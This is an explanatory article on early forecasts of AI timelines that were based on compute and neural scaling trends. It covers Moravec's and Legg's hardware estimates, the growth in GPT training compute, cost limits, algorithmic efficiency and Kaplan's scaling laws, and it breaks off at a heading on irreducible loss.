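# Early forecasting of AI timelines from neural scaling trends

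## Which events led people to forecast general AI from the scaling of neural networks?

An AI timeline is a forecast, usually a probability for each year, of when artificial intelligence will match people at most intellectual or economically valuable work. Researchers have made such forecasts since the field began. Between about 2018 and 2022, a few of them, along with some outside writers, began to base their forecasts on how much computation a machine would need to match human ability and when somebody would be able to pay for it. They had noticed that language models, programs that predict text, improved steadily as developers trained them with more computation. Three models from the San Francisco laboratory OpenAI prompted most of this work: GPT-1 in June 2018, GPT-2 in February 2019 and GPT-3 in May 2020.

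### The basic terms

A neural network is a long series of simple arithmetic operations. It multiplies the numbers representing its input by other numbers stored inside it, adds up the results and passes them on through many layers. The stored numbers are called parameters, and their count is the usual measure of a network's size. They start out random. In training, a computer gives the network a stretch of text, compares its prediction of the next word with the actual next word, and adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this an enormous number of times. The loss is the network's average error on text it has not seen, so lower is better.

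*The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), by Gwern Branwen, an independent essayist who writes under a pseudonym, describes what a model learns as its loss falls. A program that guesses blindly needs 8 bits to identify each character. Once it has learned how often letters and spaces occur, it needs about 5. Learning spelling and common words reduces that to 3 or 4, and learning which words tend to appear together reduces it to below 3. At around 2 bits, the sentences start to make sense. People need about 0.7 bits when guessing characters in the same way. The late gains are tiny. A model that always picks the right pronoun for a woman named Janelle beats one that picks at random by less than 0.02 bits per character, although any reader would notice the wrong pronoun. Branwen concluded that models learn most of their reasoning while eliminating the last fractions of a bit.

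Our World in Data defines a FLOP as one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train a model. Laboratories at the time often used a larger unit, the petaflop/s-day, which is the number of operations a machine performs in a day at 10¹⁵ operations a second. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* rounds this to 10²⁰ FLOP.

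Forecasters predicted different events. *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. Other writers used the term more loosely, for a machine of roughly human-level ability. Transformative AI (TAI) is AI whose effect on the world is at least as large as that of the industrial revolution. A system that automated only scientific research might be transformative without meeting Davidson's definition of AGI, and a program that met that definition might change little for years if firms were slow to adopt it. Forecast dates for AGI and TAI therefore cannot be compared directly, and a difference between them does not imply that the forecasters disagree.

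### Forecasts from hardware

People were using computing power to forecast when AI would arrive long before GPT-1. The best-known early forecast came from Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University. *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) starts with the retina, because robot vision programs already did a similar job. These programs need about 100 instructions to detect one edge or one movement. The retina makes about a million of these detections ten times a second, so a computer needs a billion instructions a second to match it, or 1,000 MIPS (millions of instructions per second). The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so Moravec estimated that matching the whole brain would take 100 million MIPS.

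Moravec used chess to check his estimate of the brain's computing power. The specialised chips in IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, did the work of a 3-million-MIPS computer, about a thirtieth of that estimate. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. This supports the estimate less than it seems to, because the fraction is calculated from the estimate itself and has no independent evidence behind it.

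Moravec expected machines to imitate people once the necessary hardware cost about $1,000, which he put in the 2020s. The supercomputers of 1998 were already within a factor of a hundred of the target, but he thought nobody would use a twenty-million-dollar machine to imitate one person when human labor was so cheap. The date depends heavily on how fast computers improve. AI programs in 1998 ran on about 500 MIPS, which left a 200,000-fold gap, or between 17 and 18 doublings. With a doubling every year, the pace Moravec saw in the late 1990s, the gap closes around 2016. With a doubling every 18 months, as in the 1980s, it closes around 2024, and with one every two years, as in the early post-war decades, around 2033.

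Moravec also blamed AI's poor record on a lack of computing power. Computers became a hundred thousand times more powerful between 1960 and 1990, but the typical AI program still ran at about 1 MIPS, because research groups multiplied, budgets shrank and each group bought cheaper machines. If that is right, thirty years of disappointment are weak evidence about what AI could do with more computing power. The argument also assumes that researchers will develop good software once they have the machines. Moravec had some evidence for this. Programs that read printed text or transcribed speech had improved as computers grew faster, and had come to rely on learning from examples instead of hand-written rules. Even so, he allowed for a long lag. In *Rise of the Robots*, he expected machines with the same computing power, 100 trillion instructions a second, to start to rival human intelligence only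 by 2050. He expected affordable hardware to arrive well before AGI, though people have often read his hardware date as his forecast for AGI.

Shane Legg, a researcher at University College London who would soon co-found DeepMind, took nearly the opposite view of the bottleneck. In a December 2009 blog post, *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, he plotted fifty years of supercomputer speeds and extended the line to about 10¹⁸ operations a second by 2020 and 10²⁰ before 2030. He concluded that computing power was unlikely to hold AGI back, and that the open question was whether researchers could find the right algorithms. Drawing on neuroscience, he argued that the brain appeared to use a form of reinforcement learning (learning from reward) that computer scientists already understood fairly well. The cortex was harder, but he guessed that within ten years some development of existing learning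 methods could fill its role. His most likely year for roughly human-level AGI was 2025, his average was 2028, and he put 90 per cent of his probability between 2018 and 2036.

In the comments, Carl Shulman objected that the range was too narrow. He said that other people with comparable knowledge disagreed, including the cognitive scientist Josh Tenenbaum, and that Legg needed to explain why they were wrong. Legg replied that cognitive science was unlikely to help much with AGI, and that the few people he knew who followed both neuroscience and computing trends had roughly similar estimates, though he conceded they were probably a biased sample. Shulman had the stronger argument, because the 2028 figure rested on one well-placed person's sense of how fast two fields were moving, and the chart of supercomputers did little to constrain it.

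### From GPT-1 to the large models of 2022

Moravec had a few examples linking computing power to what programs could do, and Legg had a hardware trend. The GPT models later provided what both lacked, an example of a single learning method that kept improving as it received more computation.

GPT-1 was a transformer, a network design that Google researchers had introduced in 2017. OpenAI trained it for a month on eight graphics processors, using a few thousand books, and then trained it a little further on each task it was to perform. OpenAI's staff observed that the model got better at the tasks as it got better at predicting text, and they expected more computation and data to help. They tested this with GPT-2, which *Better language models and their implications* (OpenAI, 2019) called a "direct scale-up" of GPT-1, with more than ten times the parameters and more than ten times the data.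 GPT-2 was trained only to predict the next word of 8 million web pages, yet it began to answer questions, summarise and translate, though rather badly.

GPT-3 was more than a hundred times larger again. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) tested it on new tasks without changing its parameters. They put an instruction into its input, sometimes with one worked example or several (typically 10 to 100). On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, it answered 64.3 per cent correctly with no examples, 68.0 per cent with one and 71.2 per cent with several. Brown and colleagues also trained seven smaller versions, down to 125 million parameters, and found that performance on most tasks rose fairly smoothly with size. The gap between scores with and without examples often widened with size, so the bigger models seemed better at learning a task from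 examples in the input. GPT-3 still did poorly on some tests of reading comprehension and of judging whether one sentence follows from another.

The table gives the main steps, with estimates of training compute from Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of AI models.

| Model | Developer | Date | Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | OpenAI | June 2018 | about 0.1 billion | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ |
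| GPT-2 | OpenAI | February 2019 | 1.5 billion | 1.9 × 10²¹ |
| Turing-NLG | Microsoft | February 2020 | 17 billion | 1.6 × 10²² |
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | May 2020 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | Microsoft and Nvidia | October 2021 | 530 billion | 8.6 × 10²³ |
| PaLM | Google | April 2022 | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

On these figures, training compute rose about 17,000-fold in the two years from GPT-1 to GPT-3, then only eightfold in the two years to PaLM. The estimates are rough. OpenAI put GPT-1 at 0.96 petaflop/s-days, about 8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, more than four times Epoch AI's estimate. That discrepancy is small compared with the hundredfold increase from each GPT to the next.

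### The scaling hypothesis

A month after GPT-2 appeared, the reinforcement-learning researcher Richard Sutton published *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), a short essay describing a pattern that had recurred in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In each field, researchers built their own knowledge of the problem into their programs, which helped for a while. Then a more general method, using search or learning and much more computation, overtook those programs. Sutton did not predict when AGI would arrive or plot a curve, but his essay gave people who wanted to make forecasts a reason to focus on computation and worry less about which new idea would come next.

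Branwen went much further after GPT-3. Under the strong scaling hypothesis, set out in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, researchers who have a network design that scales can simply train ever larger networks on varied data, and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge because it is the easiest way to do well on all of it. Arithmetic shows how this might work. A small network does best by memorising sums, since it can store tens of thousands of them in the space that a general rule for addition would take up. Text on the scale of the internet contains far more sums than that, so at some point the rule takes up less space than the memorised sums, and training favours the rule. Branwen thought that GPT-3's ability to learn from examples had arisen in the same way, but this was a conjecture, and nobody had yet looked inside GPT-3 to check it.

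Branwen attributed the weak scaling hypothesis to DeepMind. It holds that size matters, but that AGI will also need several separate components, rather like the modules of a mammalian brain, and that researchers must invent and tune each one before enlarging it. Branwen borrowed words about finding the right algorithms from Legg's 2009 post to describe this view, and guessed that the programme would take DeepMind another decade or two.

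The year AGI will arrive is easier to forecast if the strong hypothesis is true, because the date then depends mainly on money and chips, and forecasters can extrapolate trends in both. If the weak hypothesis is true, the date depends on inventions, which forecasters can't predict from trends in computing power.

The idea had looked like numerology to Branwen in 2004, and as late as 2020 Branwen had expected the gains to start tailing off by about 100 billion parameters. The essay lists several ways the strong hypothesis could have failed. Learning to reason might have required more text than exists, impossibly large models, or a different kind of network. GPT-3 eased these worries but did not rule them out. Branwen also knew of no one who had predicted quantitatively that GPT-3's new abilities would appear at that size. Researchers could predict a model's loss but not what it could do at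 a given loss, and every later attempt to forecast a date from the loss curve had to work around this problem.

### Why few laboratories acted, and who was watching

Branwen estimated that GPT-3 cost roughly $5 million to train, a large sum for a research project but a small one for Google. Yet in late October 2020, five months after its release, Branwen could find no new dense model (one that uses all its parameters on every input) larger than Microsoft's 17-billion-parameter Turing-NLG. Branwen saw a hardware overhang, meaning that affordable hardware already exceeded what anyone was using for AI, and blamed a lack of conviction. In Branwen's account, Google Brain wanted results it could use in products, while DeepMind had secure funding and its own plan. OpenAI lacked the money and staff to beat DeepMind using the same approach, so it had little to lose by betting on scale.

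This is an outsider's reading of other people's motives, and one of the numbers behind it is now in doubt. Branwen pointed out that GPT-3 had used only about twice the compute of AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program of 2017. *Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024) likewise placed AlphaGo Zero above 10²³ FLOP. But Epoch AI has since listed it at 6.5 × 10²⁰, which would mean GPT-3 used nearly 500 times as much. The broader point still holds, since Google could evidently have afforded to train a model like GPT-3. The same database lists two other systems from Google's laboratories at 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP, about a third of GPT-3's total. They are AlphaStar, which played the video game StarCraft II in 2019, and the chatbot Meena, from January 2020.

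Few people took the trend seriously enough to forecast from it. Some of those who did worked in AI laboratories, including Dario Amodei and Ilya Sutskever, who both co-wrote the GPT-3 paper and whom Branwen counted among the real believers. They saw results first, and their employer's strategy depended on the trend continuing. Others, including Davidson and Ajeya Cotra, worked for Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that was funding efforts to reduce the risks of advanced AI and wanted to know how much time it had to do so. Cotra's report on biological anchors became the most detailed forecast of the period. Others were independent writers like Branwen and contributors to forums such as LessWrong, who checked one another's calculations in the comments.

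By the second anniversary of GPT-3, other large laboratories had taken up scaling. Branwen's *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, which began as a Reddit post in May 2022, lists Gopher, Chinchilla and Gato from DeepMind and PaLM from Google. Meta released OPT-175B that same month. According to Rahman and colleagues, it was the first model trained with more than 10²³ FLOP that anyone could download. They count 21 models above that threshold published in 2022 and 42 in 2023. From reading papers and arguing online, Branwen still had the impression that the overwhelming majority of deep-learning researchers had no interest in scaling and that many were hostile to it.

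## How fast was training compute growing, and how long could the growth last?

In May 2018, a month before GPT-1 appeared, OpenAI's *AI and compute*, by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, reported that the training compute of the largest AI systems had grown more than 300,000-fold since 2012, doubling every 3.4 months. Growth at the pace of Moore's law, under which the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, would have produced only a sevenfold increase. Forecasters argued about the reported growth rate for the next four years.

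### How OpenAI measured the trend

The chart covers 15 systems that were well known, used a lot of compute for their time and had enough published detail to estimate that compute. The earliest is AlexNet, the image classifier that set off the deep-learning boom in 2012. The chart also includes DeepMind's Atari player DQN, the speech recogniser DeepSpeech2, Google's translation system and a program that played the video game Dota 2. The most recent systems are DeepMind's game programs AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, from late 2017.

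Amodei and Hernandez counted the operations when a paper described its network fully. AlexNet performs about 0.75 billion multiply-and-add steps on each image, each of which counts as two operations. Learning from an image takes about three times as much work as classifying it. AlexNet went through 1.2 million images 90 times, which comes to nearly 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, or 0.0054 petaflop/s-days. For less detailed papers, they multiplied the number of chips by their running time and their speed, which they usually assumed was a third of the maximum. This method gives a similar figure for AlexNet, 0.0058 petaflop/s-days.

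The other end of the trend is less certain because it depends on AlphaGo Zero, which OpenAI put at about 1,860 petaflop/s-days. With Epoch AI's much lower estimate, the rise since AlexNet shrinks from 300,000-fold to about 1,400-fold. But Neural Architecture Search, a project in which a program tried 12,800 network designs, had already used at least 4,000 times as much compute as AlexNet before AlphaGo Zero came out. Growth far outpaced Moore's law either way, but the exact doubling time depends on a few uncertain data points.

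At one doubling every 3.4 months, compute was growing about 11.5-fold a year, which OpenAI rounded to 10. Better chips explained part of this growth, but most of it came from researchers finding ways to use more chips at once and becoming willing to pay for them. Most of the results from 2012 to 2014 used between one and eight graphics processors, and the large ones from 2014 to 2016 used 10 to 100. When OpenAI later extended the data back to 1959, it found that compute had doubled about every two years until 2012, close to Moore's law.

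Amodei and Hernandez accepted that growth dependent on spending would have to slow when the money ran out, but they thought that limit was some way off. The largest training runs used hardware costing a few million dollars, while the world spent about $1 trillion a year on hardware.

### When one training run would cost as much as US output

This estimate of the limit assumes that the compute a dollar buys doubles every two years, or grows 1.41-fold a year. If training compute grows 11.5-fold a year, the cost of the largest run grows about 8.2-fold a year (11.5 ÷ 1.41). The table applies these rates starting from GPT-3, at about $5 million in May 2020.

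| May of | Training compute (FLOP) | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 3.1 × 10²³ | $5 million |
| 2021 | 3.6 × 10²⁴ | $41 million |
| 2022 | 4.1 × 10²⁵ | $330 million |
| 2023 | 4.8 × 10²⁶ | $2.7 billion |
| 2024 | 5.5 × 10²⁷ | $22 billion |
| 2025 | 6.4 × 10²⁸ | $180 billion |
| 2026 | 7.4 × 10²⁹ | $1.5 trillion |
| 2027 | 8.5 × 10³⁰ | $12 trillion |

The United States produced about $20 trillion of goods and services a year when GPT-3 came out. Even with output growing 3 per cent a year, a single training run would cost more than the country's annual output by about September 2027. If GPT-3 had cost a tenth as much, the date would be only 13 months later.

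*AI and Compute* (Lohn and Musser, 2022), a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, made a similar calculation, using Google's cloud prices, of when the cost of staying on OpenAI's trend would pass US output. With constant prices, this would happen in June 2026. It would happen in November 2026 if compute per dollar doubled every four years, and in May 2027 if it doubled every two years. The trend would have become implausible well before then, because by May 2023 a single training run would have cost about $13 billion, as much as the entire search for the Higgs boson.

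There might not be enough chips either. Lohn and Musser estimated that data centres received about 35 million AI chips a year and that each chip lasted three years. If the trend continued, a single model would need every one of those chips for three years by December 2025. Ten times as many chips would delay this by only a year. Their third constraint was communication between chips. The largest models no longer fitted on one chip, and each copy of Megatron-Turing NLG was spread over 280 chips. Moving results between so many chips takes time, and some experts doubted that developers could divide the work much further.

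They concluded that the trend would break within two or three years at the latest, and that progress would then depend more on better algorithms and specialised applications. The first claim was sound, because compute couldn't keep growing 11.5-fold a year for long under any plausible inputs. The second doesn't follow from the first, because compute could grow much more slowly than that and still grow very fast.

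### Did rapid growth mean that AGI was near?

Ryan Carey had worked out similar limits in *Interpreting AI compute trends* (2018), published within two months of OpenAI's post. He used a doubling time of 3.5 months. According to AI Impacts, the forecasting project that hosted his analysis, this was the figure OpenAI first published. Carey put the cost of AlphaGo Zero at about $10 million, including preliminary experiments, and expected the cost of the largest run to grow tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. A technology company willing to spend $20 billion, about the annual research budget of Amazon or Google, could keep up for 3.5 to 4.5 years. The US government could keep up for five or six years if it spent 1 per cent of national output, as it had on the Manhattan Project. Specialised chips that made compute a thousand times cheaper would add another three or four years. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's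 chief technology officer, had told a congressional committee that he expected the trend to continue for five years on existing types of hardware. Carey thought this bold, because private companies would have dropped out by then.

Even a few more years of such growth could matter a great deal, though. Carey calculated the compute needed to simulate a human brain from birth to the age of eighteen. The median published estimate was 10¹⁸ operations a second, which over eighteen years comes to about 7 million petaflop/s-days, or 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If the trend held, training runs would reach that amount within 3.5 years, by early 2022. They actually came close about three and a half years after that. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train. But estimates of the brain's computing power varied so widely that the requirement could be anywhere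 from 200 petaflop/s-days, which AlphaGo Zero had already passed on OpenAI's figure, to 70 trillion.

This amount of compute would produce a machine with an eighteen-year-old's abilities only if its learning algorithm were as efficient as a person's. Carey had reason to doubt that it would be, because AlphaGo Zero needed 2.5 million games to become superhuman at Go, which would take a person 285 years at an hour a game. Running a simulated brain for that long would postpone the milestone by 14 months. Simulating the evolution of nervous systems, a much more demanding target, would remain out of reach for decades. Carey did not name a year for AGI but suggested, as a rough test, that anyone who thinks AGI is further from AlphaGo Zero than AlphaGo Zero was from AlexNet should expect it to take more than six years.

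In *Reinterpreting "AI and Compute"* (2018, revised in 2019), Ben Garfinkel argued that the same data could just as easily support pessimism. People were surprised by how fast compute was growing. If they had underestimated the growth rate, then the progress they had seen had taken more compute than they realised, and each unit of compute had achieved less. They would also have overestimated how long the growth could last, so progress should slow fairly soon and leave AI less capable than they had hoped. Garfinkel compared this to drug research, where people take it as a bad sign for future drugs when spending soars but discoveries stay level.

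Garfinkel wrote that to support the optimistic reading, someone would have to estimate the compute that human-level performance requires, show that it will become available before the growth stops, and explain why having it would be nearly enough. Carey's milestones addressed the first two points, but Carey only assumed the third, through the condition about efficient learning. Given the evidence available in 2018, Garfinkel was right that a chart of compute could not by itself make AGI seem much nearer, because it did not show how much systems would improve with more compute. But his own conclusion also had a gap, because slower growth in compute need not mean disappointing systems if the next few orders of magnitude bring large gains.

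### The slowdown and its size

By 2020 the largest models had fallen behind the trend. Lohn and Musser calculated that the largest model of May 2020 should have used about 20,000 petaflop/s-days, but GPT-3 used only 3,640. In *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening* (2021), Lyzhov pointed out that catching up a year later would have taken a training run about 100 times the size of GPT-3's and cost $0.2 billion to $1.5 billion.

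*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) used a larger dataset of 123 notable systems dating back to 1952. Training compute doubled about every 21 months until 2010 and about every 6 months after that. Starting with DeepMind's AlphaGo in late 2015, a separate group of systems used much more compute than the main trend, and compute within this group doubled more slowly, about every 10 months.

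Their data are consistent with OpenAI's for the years both cover. When Sevilla and colleagues looked only at systems from September 2012 to December 2017, they found a doubling time of 3.7 months. The results diverge when later systems are included. One possible explanation is that a single trend slowed after 2017. Sevilla and colleagues preferred the explanation that OpenAI had mixed two groups of systems with different budgets, and that the arrival of the expensive group made growth look faster than it was in either group. They admitted they were not confident in this distinction. They had picked out the expensive systems by eye and then chosen a numerical cut-off to match. The 10-month doubling time came from only 16 of these systems, with a 95 per cent interval of 7.7 to 17.1 months.

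AlphaGo Zero also complicates this estimate. Sevilla and colleagues found that the training compute of record-setting systems since 2016 doubled about every 7.5 months when they excluded AlphaGo Zero and AlphaGo Master, another version of the program. If Epoch AI's lower figure for AlphaGo Zero is right, part of the apparent stall between 2017 and 2020 came from overestimating that system's compute.

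Some of the slowdown was probably real. Sevilla and colleagues listed several possible explanations: a worldwide chip shortage, the difficulty of coordinating thousands of processors, limited budgets, and the possibility that companies may have trained large models in secret. Limited budgets are the least convincing of these explanations for 2020, when the most expensive language model had cost about $5 million.

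### Andy Jones's overhang argument

Two months after GPT-3 appeared, Jones warned in *Are we in an AI overhang?* (2020) that a hardware overhang, like the one Branwen saw, could end in a sudden jump in capabilities once somebody realised what was possible. Even with perhaps $10 million in staff time added to the cost of its compute, GPT-3 was cheap for a large company. Google, Amazon and Microsoft each spent about $20 billion a year on research and a similar amount on buildings and equipment. Any of them could afford $1 billion for a model trained with 100 times as much compute as GPT-3, and Jones expected GPT-3 to trigger such projects within months.

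Compute could also become cheaper. The estimate of GPT-3's cost was based on professional chips at $10,000 each, or about $1,000 per petaflop/s-day if each chip is used for a year. A $1,000 gaming card running at its full speed for neural networks would lower that to about $25. Jones suspected that other bottlenecks would prevent anyone from getting that price, but treated it as a useful lower bound.

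Jones also considered whether data or hardware might stop a company. A model with 1,000 times GPT-3's compute would need about 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Jones thought a determined company could collect that much text, since the world's 130 million books alone contained more. Connecting 500,000 chips instead of 500 looked harder. Chip supply was also a problem, because GPT-3's hardware amounted to about 1 per cent of Nvidia's quarterly sales to data centres, and several companies building 100 times as much at once could use up everything Nvidia made. These problems might cause delays of more than a few months, but none looked permanent.

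Further growth depended on whether the larger model clearly outperformed people at many kinds of paid work. If it did, investors might fund another 1,000-fold increase, up to about $1 trillion a run. If not, Jones expected growth to slow to the pace of ordinary hardware improvement.

Jones was right that training compute had room to grow but overestimated how quickly it would. PaLM came almost two years after GPT-3 and used only eight times as much compute. According to Epoch AI, the first training run above 10²⁶ FLOP, more than 300 times GPT-3's total, was xAI's Grok-3 in February 2025. Jones's argument does explain why a slowdown around 2020 was weak evidence that scaling had reached its limit. Companies had fallen behind the trend while spending a tiny fraction of what they could afford, so they could speed up again once they decided larger models were worth the money.

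### Growth since 2020

According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, the training compute of leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, for a total rise of around 10,000-fold. OpenAI's original trend would have produced a rise of more than a million-fold in the same time.

| Estimate | Systems and period | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
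| OpenAI | Largest, 2012–2018 | 3.4 months | 11.5-fold |
| Sevilla and colleagues | All, 1952–2010 | 21.3 months | 1.5-fold |
| Sevilla and colleagues | Excluding the most expensive, 2010–2022 | 5.7 months | 4.3-fold |
| Sevilla and colleagues | Most expensive, 2015–2022 | 9.9 months | 2.3-fold |
| Epoch AI | Leading language models, since 2020 | 5.2 months | 5-fold |

The slower trend also has a limit. Epoch AI estimates that training costs are rising 3.5-fold a year. Costs growing at that rate from GPT-3's $5 million would pass US GDP in about 2032, only five years later than in the first calculation.

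Other constraints may take effect sooner. Longer training runs account for about a third of the growth since 2018, but Epoch AI finds economic reasons to keep a run under about nine months, a limit that developers should reach around 2027. Developers could compensate with more chips, but chip production is growing more slowly than training compute. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Leading laboratories can outpace chip production for a while by taking a larger share of the chips. After that, sustaining fivefold growth would require much faster expansion by an industry whose capital spending, as Epoch AI notes, is already approaching $1 trillion a year. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion from OpenAI's spending projections,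 which imply that the company's compute will grow more slowly from about 2028.

### Gains from better algorithms

Training compute counts only the operations used in training, and better algorithms achieve more with each one. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, measured this improvement by fixing a level of performance and calculating how much compute later designs needed to reach it. Their target was AlexNet's score on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. AlexNet's five best guesses included the right label 79.1 per cent of the time. Hernandez and Brown trained newer networks, mostly from public code and with little tuning, and counted the compute each one used until it matched that score. They calculated this by multiplying the operations per image by the number of images in the collection and by the number of passes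 through it.

GoogLeNet (2014) needed 4.3 times less compute than AlexNet, ShuffleNet (2018) needed 25 times less, and EfficientNet (2019) needed 44 times less. EfficientNet made 22 times fewer passes through the images and used half as many operations on each pass. A 44-fold gain in seven years means the compute required halved about every 16 months. Hardware improving at the rate of Moore's law would have become 11 times more efficient in the same period.

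The result depends somewhat on how Hernandez and Brown set up the comparison. The original AlexNet was trained for 90 passes, longer than it needed, and the gain would have been 30-fold if its developers had stopped at 62. Adjusting the learning schedule of the newer networks often improved their measured efficiency by a factor of two to four. Progress also varied between tasks. In machine translation, the compute needed for a fixed score fell 61-fold in three years.

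Multiplying the growth in compute by the gain in algorithmic efficiency gives the growth in effective compute. For 2012 to 2018, Hernandez and Brown multiplied OpenAI's 300,000-fold rise by the 25-fold gain from ShuffleNet and got 7.5 million. They called this estimate speculative, and the doubts about AlphaGo Zero also apply to it. They thought 25 was probably too low because their method cannot count improvements that make an ability possible for the first time. For example, nobody knows how much compute the methods used before AlexNet would have needed to match it. Lohn and Musser drew a more pessimistic conclusion from the same two numbers. Because compute had grown so much more than algorithms had improved, they thought better algorithms were unlikely to make up for a slowdown in compute growth.

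A forecaster who expects spending to level off therefore needs a separate estimate of algorithmic progress, and Cotra later used this result in her biological anchors report. If budgets were frozen, a 16-month halving in the compute an algorithm needs and a two-year doubling in compute per dollar would still raise effective compute about 2.4-fold a year, or tenfold in less than three years. Whitfill and colleagues estimate faster algorithmic progress for recent language models, about 3.5-fold a year. But in their model, researchers improve algorithms by running experiments, which also take compute. If that is right, a slowdown in compute growth would also slow algorithmic progress, and the 2.4-fold figure is too high for a period of frozen budgets.

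## What do scaling laws predict, and what do they leave out?

Growth in effective compute helps a forecaster only if they can estimate how much the extra compute improves a model. From 2017 on, researchers could do this for one measure, the loss. They trained networks of many sizes, plotted the losses and found that the points lay close to a simple curve, whose formula is called a scaling law. They could then extend the curve to predict the loss of models nobody had trained yet.

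### How a power law works

Most scaling laws are power laws, in which every tenfold increase in compute multiplies the loss by the same fraction, set by an exponent. With an exponent of 0.05, about right for language models, the fraction is 10^−0.05, or 0.89, so a tenfold increase removes 11 per cent of the loss. A model with a loss of 3.00 would improve to 2.67 with 10 times the compute, 2.38 with 100 times and 2.12 with 1,000 times. Each step takes ten times as much compute as the one before and lowers the loss by slightly less. Halving the loss takes about a million times the compute.

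A power law appears as a straight line on a chart whose axes both go up in factors of ten, so it is easy to extend. The papers on language models mostly measure loss in nats per token. A nat is about 1.44 bits and a token is usually several characters, so these losses can't be compared directly with Branwen's bits per character.

### Power laws before GPT-3

Hestness, Narang and colleagues at the Chinese search company Baidu looked for such laws in translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017). They trained leading network designs in each field on random samples of the available data, roughly doubling the sample each time. For each sample, they searched for the best model size and measured the error on examples they had held back. The experiments took about 50 years of processor time.

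The error followed a power law in all four fields, but the exponents differed widely. For image classification the exponent was 0.309, so nine times as much data halves the error. For models predicting the next word it was 0.066, so halving the loss would take about 39,000 times as much data. Most earlier theory had predicted 0.5 or 1, so researchers had to measure the exponent in each field.

The power law also had limits for both small and large datasets. With fewer than about 25 images of each kind of object, the classifiers did no better than guessing. With enough data, Hestness and colleagues expected the error rate to reach a floor, because some errors come from mislabelled examples or real randomness in the data. They had reached that floor only on toy problems.

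They found that a better network design lowered the whole line without making it steeper. If that were always true, a new design would be worth a fixed multiple of data at any model size. The transformer seems to be an exception. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a February 2026 blog post, describes its advantage over the older LSTM design as growing with scale.

### Kaplan's three laws

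In January 2020, four months before GPT-3, *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) presented the laws that most later forecasts relied on. The researchers, working mainly at OpenAI, trained transformers ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion on 22 million to 23 billion tokens of web text. They fitted a separate law for each factor that could limit a model's performance.

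| Limiting factor | Fitted loss, nats per token | Fall in loss per tenfold increase | Range tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters (N) | (8.8 × 10¹³ ÷ N)^0.076 | 16% | 6 orders of magnitude |
| Training tokens (D) | (5.4 × 10¹³ ÷ D)^0.095 | 20% | over 2 orders of magnitude |
| Compute (C, in petaflop/s-days) | (3.1 × 10⁸ ÷ C)^0.050 | 11% | 8 orders of magnitude |

Each law holds only when the other factors are plentiful. The compute law also assumes that the developer divides the budget optimally between model size and training. Other design choices mattered surprisingly little. For example, the ratio of a network's width to its depth could vary 40-fold with only a slight effect on the loss.

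Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. For every token, each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes its prediction and four when training corrects it. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, so the formula gives 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP, in line with Epoch AI's estimate. A developer with a fixed compute budget has to choose how to divide it, because a larger model must be trained on less text.

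Kaplan and colleagues concluded that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model about 5.4 times as large and use only 1.9 times as much data. They described the loss during training as the sum of two terms, one that shrinks with model size (exponent 0.077) and one that shrinks with the number of training steps (exponent 0.76). The training term shrinks so much faster that model size soon becomes the main limit. On this analysis, the way to reach a given loss with the least compute is to train a very large model and stop while its loss is still about 10 per cent above the level where it would settle.

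This reversed an earlier finding by Hestness and colleagues at Baidu that the best model size grows more slowly than the data. But they had asked which model best fits a given dataset, not how to get the lowest loss for a given amount of compute.

### Extending the curve to GPT-3

Brown and colleagues followed this advice, training much larger models on many fewer tokens than was usual. They trained all eight of their models on 300 billion tokens each. The results extended Kaplan's compute trend by two more orders of magnitude with little or no departure from a straight line. In their version of the law, the loss is 2.57 × C^−0.048, where C is compute in petaflop/s-days. For GPT-3's 3,640 petaflop/s-days, this gives 1.73 nats per token.

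A trend that holds over a hundredfold extension deserves some trust, and OpenAI later extrapolated much further. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), shortly after GPT-4's training began, OpenAI's researchers very accurately predicted the model's final loss on a collection of the company's own code, using only models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute.

Other developers had less tidy results. DeepMind's *Scaling Language Models* (2021) found a nearly straight line for models from 417 million to 7.1 billion parameters, but the 280-billion-parameter Gopher did worse than that line predicted on many kinds of text. Either Gopher had too little training or the trend was bending, and neither the chart nor existing theory could show which. Kaplan and colleagues had no solid explanation of their scaling laws, and admitted that without one it was hard to know when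 to trust the laws.

### Irreducible loss

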